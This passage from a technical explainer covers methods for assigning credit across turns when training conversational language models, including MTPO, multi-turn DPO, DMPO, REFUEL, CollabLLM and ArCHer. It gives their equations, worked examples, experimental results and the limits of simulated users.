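Without scores there may be no best assistant in the usual sense, so MTPO looks for one that no rival beats more than half the time. Let $\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the probability that a rater prefers a conversation by policy $\pi$ to one by policy $\pi'$. The goal is

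$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In the example with three assistants, the solution is to behave like each of them a third of the time. Shani and colleagues also penalise each policy for drifting from the starting model, and they prove that the game then has exactly one equilibrium.

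To improve single replies, MTPO needs a Q-value based on preferences. Write $s_{T+1}$ for the complete transcript and $D_k$ for the Kullback-Leibler divergence between $\pi$ and the starting model at turn $k$. Then

$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\mathcal{P}(s_{T+1} \succ \pi') - \beta\sum_{k=t}^{T} D_k \;\Big|\; s_t, a_t\Big]$$

Apart from the penalty, this is the probability that the conversation will beat one by the rival $\pi'$ if the assistant gives reply $a_t$ at the current point in the transcript and then continues as usual. The rival starts again from the user's first message.

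Suppose conversations with the wrong database assumption beat a fresh conversation 20% of the time, while conversations with a question about versions beat it 60% of the time. Ignoring the penalty, the Q-values of the two replies are then 0.2 and 0.6. If an equally good rival instead took over from the current transcript, it would inherit any mistake already made and win half the time after either reply, so the two replies would look equally good. When the rival starts from the beginning, a reply can lose credit for leading the conversation somewhere a better assistant would not have gone.

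Shani and colleagues then prove that improving replies one state at a time improves the whole conversation. Without the penalty terms, their result for an old policy, a new policy and any fixed rival $\bar\pi$ is

$$\mathcal{P}(\pi_{\text{new}} \succ \bar\pi) - \mathcal{P}(\pi_{\text{old}} \succ \bar\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{new}}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_a \big(\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s_t) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s_t)\big)\,Q^{\pi_{\text{old}},\bar\pi}(s_t,a)\Big]$$

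We can see this by replacing the old policy with the new policy one turn at a time. First the new policy writes only the first reply, then the first two, and so on until it writes them all. Each replacement changes the win rate by one term of the sum over $t$, so the terms add up to the total difference. If the new policy shifts probability towards replies with higher Q-values at every state, no term is negative, so the win rate against $\bar\pi$ cannot fall.

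The update itself is a form of mirror descent, a method that improves a policy in steps while keeping each new version close to the last. At step $k$ the rival is the assistant's own current version:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)^{\beta\eta}\;\pi_k(a \mid s)^{1-\beta\eta}\;\exp\big(\eta\,Q^{\pi_k,\pi_k}(s,a)\big)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The first two factors keep the new policy near the starting model and the current one, and the third favours replies that lead to more wins. If the assumption and the question each start with a probability of 50% and have Q-values of 0.2 and 0.6, one step with $\eta = 1$ and no penalty raises the question's probability to about 60%.

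The proof assumes exact Q-values and a separate probability for every reply in every state, neither of which a language model has. Under these assumptions, the policy converges to the equilibrium, and the bound on its distance from the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to $1/k$. In their experiments, Shani and colleagues had the current policy hold two conversations from each opening and used a previously trained preference model to estimate which would win. A second network predicted the value of the conversation at each turn, and they used its predictions to estimate each reply's advantage. They also left out the part of the update that keeps each new policy close to the previous one, so the proof does not cover the algorithm they tested.

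### Teachers and car dealers

The main experiment, *Education Dialogue*, used the simulated teacher and student described earlier. Gemini Ultra wrote example conversations on subjects such as photosynthesis, and Shani and colleagues trained small T5 models to imitate the two sides. They then trained the teacher further using preferences from Gemini Ultra, which they instructed to favour clear and enthusiastic teaching and active participation.

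The baselines included a teacher trained only by imitation and the teachers discussed earlier. Those earlier teachers learned a reward model either from choices between two replies or from comparisons of whole conversations. The table gives the win rate of an MTPO variant in which the assistant and its rival both mix the current policy with the starting one. Gemini Ultra judged 1,000 conversations for each comparison.

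| MTPO variant compared with | Teacher with 770 million parameters | Teacher with 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 91.4% | 95.9% |
| Reward model from choices between two replies | 72.3% | 93–95% |
| Reward model from whole conversations | 71.2% | 86.1% |

The result is given as a range because the paper's two entries for that comparison differ slightly. With a smaller judge, Flan-T5 XL, the variant's lead was narrower: it won 58.8% of the time against the teacher trained with a reward model from whole conversations. Standard MTPO won 56.7% of the time against the same teacher with the same judge.

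Both methods in the last row learned from whole conversations and estimated the value of each turn. One trained the assistant to maximize a fixed learned score, and the other trained it to beat its current self. The result therefore supports the second approach but is little evidence about how to assign credit. No baseline gave every reply the same score. Dropping the hidden score did not help by itself. Among teachers trained on choices between two replies, the one with a reward model beat the one with a preference model 62.8% of the time. Shani and colleagues suspect that the teacher with the preference model moved further from the starting model by optimizing for inaccurate preferences.

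In the second experiment, *Car Dealer*, a model tried to sell a car to a simulated customer for as much as possible. The sale price gave an exact score, which Shani and colleagues could use directly in one method and convert into preferences for another.

| Source of feedback | Training on scores | MTPO |
|---|---|---|
| Actual prices, or preferences computed from them | 58.4 | 57.1 |
| Models trained on recorded preferences | 53.2 | 58.6 |

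The figures are average rewards based on the sale price, over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals of ±0.2 or ±0.3. MTPO came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on the price, although preferences don't measure how much better one sale was than another. Its lead in the second row is surprising, because the preferences there followed the Bradley-Terry model. But MTPO also did better with a learned preference model than with correct preferences, which suggests that details of training matter about as much as the choice of method.

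These were small models even in 2024, and Shani and colleagues called the work a proof of concept.

A later method by Gao and colleagues avoids MTPO's additional value network, as Zhang and colleagues note in their survey. Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, kept MTPO's game between two policies but compared the two conversations after every turn and added up the results. By their analysis, their algorithm needs a number of updates proportional to $1/\epsilon$ to get within $\epsilon$ of equilibrium, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ for MTPO. They also report considerable improvements on multi-turn conversations.

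Comparing at every turn gives more feedback, but it also changes the goal. Wu and colleagues intend that when two conversations end equally well, the one that was better early on gets more credit. In the website conversation, confident instructions might win the first eight comparisons and lose only the last two, so the total would favour the conversation that broke the site. A rater who could foresee the problem would not prefer those instructions early on, but then the final comparison would have been enough.

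GRPO's single score has become a common starting point for training models that act over many turns. Three papers from the summer of 2026, *RTPO*, *TRACE* and *PBSD*, aim to replace it with something more precise.

### Direct methods

DPO can also learn from whole conversations, and it needs no new ones during training. In the single-turn version, a reply's score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes it than the starting model does, plus a constant that depends on the prompt. The constant cancels when two replies answer the same prompt. The obvious extension to a conversation $\tau$ adds up the scores of its replies:

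$$g(\tau) = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log\sigma\big(g(\tau_c) - g(\tau_r)\big)$$

Here $\tau_c$ is the chosen conversation and $\tau_r$ the rejected one. Training raises the probability of every reply in $\tau_c$ and lowers that of every reply in $\tau_r$, weighting all replies equally, so it penalizes good replies in rejected conversations, as GRPO does.

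Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, worked out when this loss is correct. The true score of a conversation equals $g(\tau)$, plus a constant that cancels between conversations with the same opening, plus

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Big(V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big)$$

This term has the same form as the luck term in Pan and Schölkopf's split. It is zero when a program answers the model, because the same code always produces the same output. A person may react in many ways, so the term is not zero in conversation, and leaving it out makes the loss biased. The loss passes each difference through the curve $\sigma$ before averaging, so lucky and unlucky conversations don't simply cancel as they do in GRPO. Xiong and colleagues suggest estimating the term with a value network, but this would lose much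 of the simplicity that makes DPO attractive.

They tested the method on mathematics with a Python interpreter and at most six rounds of interaction, a setting where the problem doesn't arise. Three rounds of training raised a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from 77.5% to 83.9% on grade-school problems and from 46.1% to 51.2% on competition problems. Ordinary DPO, which also trained the model to predict the interpreter's messages, reached 81.7% and 48.9%. A multi-turn version of KTO, which learns from conversations individually labelled good or bad, reached 82.1% and 49.5%. KTO would suit thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because it doesn't need pairs.

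The chosen and rejected conversations may also differ in length. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, address this with a method called DMPO. Instead of limiting how far the policy's replies drift, they limit how far it drifts in the combinations of transcript and reply that it produces. The constant in each reply's score is then the same everywhere, but a conversation with ten replies still contains more copies of it than one with six. DMPO therefore divides each conversation's discounted sum by the sum of its discount weights, which turns both into averages and lets the constant cancel. Counting turns from $t = 0$, the resulting weight on a reply is

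$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}$$

With ten replies and $\gamma = 0.9$, the second reply has a weight of 0.85, the ninth 0.13 and the tenth 0.06. These weights suit the website conversation, where the second reply caused the harm and the tenth was an apology. But they depend only on position, so if the assistant gave good advice in nine replies and capitulated in the tenth, DMPO would put almost no weight on the tenth.

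Shi and colleagues tested DMPO on simulated shopping, science experiments and household tasks. After they removed poor examples, such as those with repeated actions, DMPO scored 0.701 to the plain sum's 0.698 on shopping, and 0.724 to 0.685 on familiar science tasks. When they used the poor examples as the rejected runs, the plain sum's performance fell rapidly as those runs got longer, while DMPO's stayed fairly steady. They describe their loss as a good approximation, since in general no loss can optimise the objective exactly in a changing environment.

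Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, argue that the derivation of DMPO counts the discount factor twice, and that Shi and colleagues do not properly justify dividing by length. They also compared the direct methods on role-played social situations such as negotiations, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows how well the model achieved its goals, out of 10.

| Training | Partner is a copy of the model | Partner is GPT-4o |
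|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.81 | 7.53 |
| DPO on one reply | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| Plain sum over whole conversations | 8.29 | 8.02 |
| DMPO | 8.28 | 8.00 |
| Short segments of equal length | 8.56 | 8.13 |

Training on whole conversations beat training on one reply, but DMPO's weights made no visible difference. SDPO gave the best results. It finds a faulty reply, has the model continue from just before it, and trains on a few turns from each version. When the rejected segment was longer than the chosen one, the model could no longer hold a normal conversation. Each figure comes from a single test run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

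Whole-conversation training does not always help much. *Expectation Confirmation Preference Optimization for Multi-Turn Conversational Recommendation Agent*, a 2025 paper on assistants that recommend products, reports limited gains from imitation and KTO on whole conversations. But methods that used simulated continuations to compare single replies made the assistant worse, so more detailed feedback is not always better. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) still uses DMPO, applying it to models that operate a computer's command line, where automatic tests determine which of two attempts was better.

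### Can people compare long conversations?

No one in these experiments had to read two long conversations and choose between them. Language models supplied the preferences in *Education Dialogue* and the ratings for SDPO, and the mathematics and computer tasks were scored automatically. A practical objection is that people would find such comparisons difficult because they would have to remember both conversations. Smith and colleagues' raters, who read finished transcripts, also often missed nonsense that was obvious to people taking part in the conversations.

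Random mistakes by raters would slow training but would not change what the model learns. If raters choose the wrong conversation 30% of the time, the average difference between good and bad conversations shrinks to 40% of its true size, and developers would need about six times as many comparisons to measure it equally well. Consistent mistakes are worse, because collecting more comparisons would only reinforce them. For example, if raters remember the last few replies best, they may reward apologizing gracefully for an error more than avoiding it.

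The difficulty also depends on the question. A rater may need an hour to decide which of two month-long conversations was better for the user's mental health, but only a moment to see which conversation produced a website that still works. Nobody has to read the transcripts to judge an outcome like the website. The rater also doesn't have to identify which reply was responsible, which can be hard even for experts. When three of SDPO's creators checked GPT-4o's choice of the faulty reply in 40 conversations, they rejected two choices on average and found about eleven ambiguous, mostly because they could not tell whether a reasonable choice was the best one.

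Even a perfect rater's preference between two conversations would partly reflect differences between the users. The conversations share only the opening request, and by the fifth turn one user may be patient and well informed while the other has stopped reading the instructions. Developers can reduce this difference by giving both conversations a longer shared history, so that they diverge only at the reply the developers want to evaluate.

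## Comparing two replies by continuing the conversation from each

In the website conversation, developers could go back to just before the second reply and have the assistant write that reply twice, once assuming a database version and once asking for it. The assistant then continues both conversations to the end with the same kind of user, and the developers compare how they turned out.

Write $R$ and $R'$ for the final scores after replies $a$ and $a'$. If the developers can really restore the state, the average difference between the scores is the credit of $a$ with $a'$ as the reference:

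$$\mathbb{E}[R - R' \mid s,a,a'] = Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a')$$

Both continuations start from the same transcript, so how well the conversation was already going can't explain a difference in their outcomes. Chance events after the reply still can, and averaging them out takes many continuations.

### What a comparison costs

In the clarifying-question example, 80% of conversations succeed after a question and 40% after an immediate answer. One pair of continuations favours the question with probability $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$ and the immediate answer with probability $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$. The other 44% of pairs are ties. The average difference is 0.4, as it should be, and its variance for a single pair is

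$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.40$$

With $n$ pairs the standard error is $\sqrt{0.40/n}$, so a standard error of 0.1 takes 40 pairs, or 80 continuations.

Most replies probably matter much less than this. If one reply leads to success 77% of the time and the other 73%, developers need about 940 pairs for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Assessing every reply in a ten-reply conversation would take about 3,600 new assistant replies, even with only 40 pairs at each turn.

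*MICA* (2026), which trains assistants for emotional support, rejects such comparisons because a tree that branches at every turn grows exponentially. With two replies at each of ten turns, it has 1,024 endings. *RTPO* compares several continuations from each point but avoids this growth by branching only from one main conversation.

*RTPO* also trains the last turn first and works backwards. This helps with the earlier problem where a good clarifying question looked worthless because the assistant made poor use of the answer. By the time training reaches the question, it has already improved the later replies. On tasks where a model uses tools over several turns, *RTPO* reports a 21.5% improvement over methods that give a whole run one score and 10.8% over turn-level methods.

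Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, compare turns from separate conversations that have reached a similar situation, which avoids branching. Before each action, the assistant writes a hidden note of what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. Turns with matching notes form a group, and each turn's credit depends on how its outcome compares with the group's average. On booking tasks with a simulated user whose messages were incomplete, a small model trained this way succeeded 76.8% of the time, compared with 72.0% with GRPO. Turns with similar notes can still have different histories, so the comparison is less controlled than one between true branches.

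### REFUEL step by step

Gao and colleagues take a single pair at each of many points and rely on the model to generalise across similar ones. Their method, REFUEL, works as follows:

1. Take an opening request from a dataset. Choose at random how many turns the conversation will have, up to five, and which turn to examine.
2. Have the current policy $\pi_k$ hold the whole conversation with a simulated user.
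3. Go back to the chosen turn, keep everything before the reply, and have $\pi_k$ write a second reply and continue to the same length.
4. Score both complete conversations with a reward model.
5. After doing this for every request, adjust the policy to fit the differences in score. Then repeat with the new policy.

The fifth step aims to raise the expected Q-value without moving far from the current policy. At each state, the best compromise is

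$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_k(a \mid s)\,\exp\big(\eta\, Q^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big)}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_{b} \pi_k(b \mid s)\,\exp\big(\eta\, Q^{\pi_k}(s,b)\big)$$

This is MTPO's update without the pull towards the starting model, and with Q-values that come from a reward model. The normalising term $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it directly, because the sum runs over every reply the model could write. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

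$$Q^{\pi_k}(s,a) = \frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s)}{\pi_k(a \mid s)} + \log Z(s)\right]$$

$Z(s)$ depends on the transcript but not on the reply. The same equation holds for $a'$ with the same $Z(s)$, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

$$Q^{\pi_k}(s,a) - Q^{\pi_k}(s,a') = \frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s)}{\pi_k(a \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_{k+1}(a' \mid s)}{\pi_k(a' \mid s)}\right]$$

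Suppose the assistant asks a question 25% of the time and otherwise answers immediately, the Q-values are 0.8 for asking and 0.4 for answering, and $\eta = 1$. The update raises the probability of asking to about 33%. The log of the ratio of new to old probability is $+0.284$ for asking and $-0.116$ for answering. Each equals the reply's Q-value minus $\log Z(s) = 0.516$, so their difference is exactly the difference between the Q-values, 0.4.

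REFUEL replaces the unknown Q-values with the two observed scores and minimises the squared error over all the pairs:

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_k(a \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a' \mid s)}{\pi_k(a' \mid s)}\right] - (R - R')\right)^2$$

Squared error is smallest on average when the prediction equals the average target, so the fit tends towards 0.4 even though each target in this example is $-1$, 0 or 1. Random variation in the user's messages also averages out, unlike when developers extend DPO to whole conversations. REFUEL also needs no separate value network, because it computes its estimates from the policy's own probabilities.

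Gao and colleagues prove that at least one of the policies from $K$ rounds of training comes close to any comparison policy that the training data cover. Ignoring constants, its shortfall in expected reward over $H$ turns is at most

$$H\sqrt{1/K} + H\sqrt{C_s\, C_a\, \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the regression's average error, and $C_s$ and $C_a$ measure coverage. $C_s$ is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the comparison policy reaches a state to how often the training policies do. $C_a$ is the same ratio for replies given in a state. If a better assistant would always ask a question at a particular point in the conversation and the current one asks 1% of the time, $C_a$ is at least 100.

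Both replies come from the current policy, so few pairs include a behavior that the policy rarely produces. If the policy asks a question 5% of the time and otherwise answers immediately, only 9.5% of pairs contrast the two, and developers need about 420 pairs to get 40 that do. These methods are better at choosing among things the assistant already does than at discovering what it almost never does.

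### Training on histories another model wrote

The second step of REFUEL takes more compute than using a transcript from a dataset, because the policy has to generate a new history each time. It does this to address a mismatch called covariate shift.

Suppose that in the dataset, a careful assistant always established the database version early. A model trained to continue these conversations learns to write good instructions for a known version. In live use, the model also writes the early replies. If they don't establish the version, the model reaches the fifth turn without that information, a situation that never appeared in its training data. Its performance therefore depends on how well it handles the states its own replies lead to, but training minimised its errors only in states the careful assistant tends to reach. One mistake can also lead to an unfamiliar state where another mistake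 is more likely.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect by training Llama 3 8B in several ways, with the larger Llama 3.1 70B simulating the user. GPT-4 then compared 500 conversations from each trained model with conversations from the original model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won at each turn. The first three rows show models trained with REBEL, a single-turn method with the same kind of regression loss.

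| Histories in training | Replies trained | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a dataset | Last only | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| From a dataset | Any turn, with continuations | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| From the model itself | Last only | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| From the model itself | Any turn, with continuations (REFUEL) | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

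Letting the model write its own histories and training on continuations each added about 2.5 points to the average, so the mismatch matters about as much here as credit assignment. With 500 comparisons, each figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so REFUEL's lead at the fifth turn over training on only the last reply (58.6% to 57.8%) could easily be chance. The pattern across turns is more convincing than any single gap. Training on the last reply with dataset histories helped most at the first turn and not at all by the fourth, while REFUEL's advantage over the original model grew.

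REFUEL's 8B model also did better than Llama 3.1 70B at the fourth and fifth turns, by 4.2 and 3.2 points. The larger model was ahead at the first three turns and on average.

In a second experiment, the user's questions came from existing conversations in a fixed order, whatever the assistant said. REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons with the original model on the same dataset of requests. Training only the last reply on the model's own histories won 73.4%, and training any turn on dataset histories won 34.4%. This is strong evidence that the mismatch between dataset histories and the model's own can seriously hurt performance. But a continuation is meant to show how a reply affects both the user's next question and the assistant's later replies, and this experiment tests only the effect on later replies.

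### CollabLLM and its study with real users

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, use continuations to make assistants ask better questions and offer more suggestions. They give each candidate reply a "multiturn-aware reward", which is the expected score of the whole conversation if the assistant gives that reply:

$$\text{MR}(a_t \mid s_t, g) = \mathbb{E}\big[R^*(\tau \mid g) \mid s_t, a_t\big]$$

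$\tau$ is the finished conversation, and $g$ is the user's goal, which the assistant can't see. The score $R^*$ is a measure of task success plus a language-model judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a length penalty. This reward is a Q-value. Replies to the same transcript can then form chosen and rejected pairs for DPO, or the reward can go directly into PPO.

GPT-4o-mini plays the user for only a few more turns, to save computation. In tests on writing documents, simulating more turns generally helped, and Wu and colleagues recommend two as a compromise. Two turns are enough to see the benefit of most clarifying questions, but not the harm from the wrong database assumption.

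In one of their examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user never requested. The other first asks how to handle such details. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. A test of the immediate result gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no solution. When the evaluation included even two or three future turns, the question scored much higher.

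The table compares the best-known version of CollabLLM, trained with DPO on fresh conversations, to the Llama 3.1 8B model it started from. The user was simulated in every conversation.

| Task | Original model | Original model, prompted to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, similarity to the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code, percentage passing tests | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
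| Mathematics, percentage correct | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

The gains are modest in absolute terms. Judged interactivity rose much more, from 46 to 92 out of 100 on documents, but training had rewarded something very similar.

CollabLLM also learned to ask for clarification when it shouldn't. On a separate test, it answered 72.3% of clear questions directly, compared with 90.4% for the original model. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3%.

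The study with real users is more important. Wu and colleagues had 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk each write a document over at least eight turns with one of the three assistants. People were 17.6% more satisfied with CollabLLM than with the original model and spent 10.4% less time. They spent 15.6% less time with CollabLLM than with the prompted model, which some people found repetitive. Later in the conversation, ratings fell for the original model and rose for CollabLLM. Some users complained that CollabLLM, too, asked for information they had already given.

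So training against a simulated user can help real users. But this study didn't include an assistant trained the same way with rewards for immediate replies only, so the evidence that looking ahead caused the improvement comes from the simulated tests.

### Do simulated users respond as people do?

An unrealistic simulated user distorts credit when its error depends on which reply it is responding to. If it instead makes every conversation 10 percentage points more likely to succeed, the error cancels when developers subtract one reply's score from the other's.

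In the clarifying-question example, 20% of real users refused to answer the question. A simulated user who always answers raises success after a question from 80% to 95%, so the question's credit compared with an immediate answer rises from 0.4 to 0.55. If a simulated user instead volunteers missing details, and this raises success after an immediate answer from 40% to 75%, the question's credit falls to 0.05. A simulated user with both habits would give the question a credit of 0.2. Sampling more continuations would make these estimates more precise but wouldn't correct the errors caused by the simulated user's behavior.

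Simulated users do have both habits. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who took the user's part in 165 airline and retail tasks. People often began with a short, incomplete request, while simulators tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers at once. When GPT-4o played the user, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29% of people's messages. When something went wrong, people complained, while simulators tended to try another approach politely. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

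The size of the error varies by task and by user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that on retail tasks where an assistant never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39% of the time with people. Part of the first gap is an artefact, because the researchers chose those tasks for having failed in all five simulated runs, so the success rate with people could not be lower. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Training an assistant on such simulations would assign credit to its replies more accurately for some users than for others.

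These are errors in success rates, but a simulated user meant for training should be judged by the assistant it produces. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One was a language model instructed to play a user, as in CollabLLM. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT. In a study modelled on CollabLLM's, 283 participants talked to two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

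| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing user, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the user based on real messages, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the user based on real messages, against trained with the role-playing user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that same simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people noticed no improvement. Using a larger model as the simulated user helped significantly only when that model had been trained on real messages.

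This shows that a large gain in simulation can bring no benefit to real users. It doesn't refute CollabLLM's result, because Suh and colleagues used GRPO with one score for the whole conversation, a smaller assistant and a different reward. CollabLLM's continuations may therefore have made better use of an imperfect simulator.

Training can make an assistant worse by fitting it to the quirks of one simulator. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an assistant trained with a simulated user that gave very predictable replies kept earning higher training rewards, but its performance rose and then fell when a different model played the user. Training with a more varied simulator led to lower rewards but better final performance with the other model.

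Training a simulated user on real messages does not fully solve the problem either. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that better assistants make worse simulated users, and they trained a model for the role. With that model as the user, GPT-4o's score on coding and mathematics fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. But when Zhou and colleagues tested the model on customer-service tasks, it resembled people less than most role-playing models did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. It may have learned how people write but still be unable to follow detailed instructions about what the customer wants.

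The most favourable evidence comes from *SimulatorArena* (2025), which used 909 conversations in which assistants tutored people in mathematics or helped them write documents. Simulators given a profile of the user's background and writing style produced ratings that had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's, which is high enough to be useful for comparing assistants. Comparing two replies at one point in a conversation is harder, because the simulator has to react correctly to the difference between them, and errors that average out over many conversations may not average out in that comparison.

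Bao and colleagues made a simulated user more realistic by hiding about 40% of its sentences from the assistant. Success fell by 11 to 13 points for most of the assistants they had trained with complete messages, and training with incomplete messages under GRPO did not reliably recover the loss. They then compared different ways of continuing the conversation from 150 places where a needed detail seemed to have gone missing. Restoring the user's original message raised success by 11 points. Asking the user to repeat it recovered 41% of that gain, or 25% in the 105 cases that passed a check. Asking every time something was missing recovered only 12%. How much credit a question deserves therefore depends heavily on when the assistant asks it, and an assistant can't learn this efficiently from a single score for the conversation.

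The score at the end can also be wrong. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, an automatic check of the final database determined whether the assistant had succeeded. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Simulating users perfectly would not fix this, because developers would still be comparing the two replies by subtracting one unreliable score from another.

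Suh and colleagues suggest branching from points in real conversations and simulating only a few turns from there, so the simulator has less time to drift from human behaviour. But an earlier assistant wrote the replies in those conversations, which brings back the mismatch REFUEL was designed to remove. Developers could avoid this by using recent conversations with the model they are training, if they have them.

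Researchers could also test whether a simulator assigns credit correctly by randomising replies to real users at a sample of turns and checking whether the difference in real outcomes matches the difference in simulated ones. Existing studies mostly compare success rates, ratings or finished assistants, and a simulator could do well on all of these while misjudging which reply helped.

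## Learning a value for each reply, and for the words within it

To continue a conversation from each of two candidate replies, developers need someone to play the user, and simulated users often respond differently from people. Developers can instead train a network on past conversations to predict how a conversation will turn out after a given reply, then use it to score new replies without continuing the conversation. Researchers call a network that predicts values or Q-values a critic.

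### Two levels of credit

In the website conversation, a good critic would put most of the blame on the second reply. But that reply may be 200 words long, and the wrong assumption about the database version appears in only a few of them. The rest may be a friendly opening and correct instructions for copying files. Zhang calls credit in such settings "doubly hierarchical", because developers need to know which reply mattered and which tokens within it did.

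Treating the whole conversation as one series of tokens makes the final reward very distant. A reward nine turns away keeps 63% of its weight with a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, but a reward 3,000 tokens away keeps only 5%, even with a discount factor of 0.999 per token. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Turn-PPO* that even a tiny discount makes token-level training diverge.

A method that treats each reply as a single choice, rather than a series of tokens, cannot compare every possible reply to find the best, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ replies of 100 tokens. A hierarchical method uses a critic to rate whole replies and ordinary token-by-token training to make the highly rated ones more probable.

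### ArCHer

Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, introduced this approach for language models. ArCHer stores every exchange as a transcript $s$, a reply $a$, a reward $r$ and the next transcript $s'$. It uses these records to train a Q-function and a value function for replies, by minimising

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{s,a,r,s'}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \bar V(s')\big)^2\Big], \qquad L_V = \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\Big[\big(V(s) - \bar Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

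The bars denote slowly updated copies of the two networks, which keep the targets from moving at every step.

In the website conversation, temporal-difference learning moves the Q-value of the second reply towards the predicted value of the transcript that follows it, about $-0.8$, rather than the final outcome of $-1$. The prediction draws on many conversations, so it is less noisy than a single outcome, but any error in $V$ carries over into $Q$.

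ArCHer can keep learning from conversations generated by older versions of the assistant. The loss for $Q$ depends on what followed a reply, whichever version wrote it, and the loss for $V$ uses new replies from the current policy. PPO instead collects new conversations for each round of updates and discards the old ones.

The critic's advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, then takes the place of the reward model's score in single-reply training. For a reply with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the update is

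$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[A(s,a) - b(s,w_{<i})\big]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w_i \mid s, w_{<i})$$

The optional baseline $b$ comes from another network, which predicts the finished reply's advantage from the words so far. Without it, every token in the reply gets the same credit. The baseline ensures that words after a wrong assumption get little blame, because the predicted advantage has already fallen. It improved results by a large margin in a city-guessing game where the model's questions were long and varied.

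Zhou and colleagues tested ArCHer on text games and a simulated online shop, mostly with GPT-2, which has about 100 million parameters. In Twenty Questions, the model had to find one of 157 words by asking yes-or-no questions, and it lost a point for each turn that didn't end in the right guess. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average score just above $-17$, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. The paper's figure of a hundredfold gain in efficiency comes from this comparison, in one game and at a rather poor score. It counts interactions with the game, not computing time.

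ArCHer also reached better final scores than the other methods on four of the five tasks and matched the best of them on the fifth, a detective game. Imitating the top 10% of conversations raised scores quickly, but they then stopped improving. An earlier method called CHAI, which has a critic choose among five replies from a fixed model, improved faster than ArCHer at first but often finished lower.

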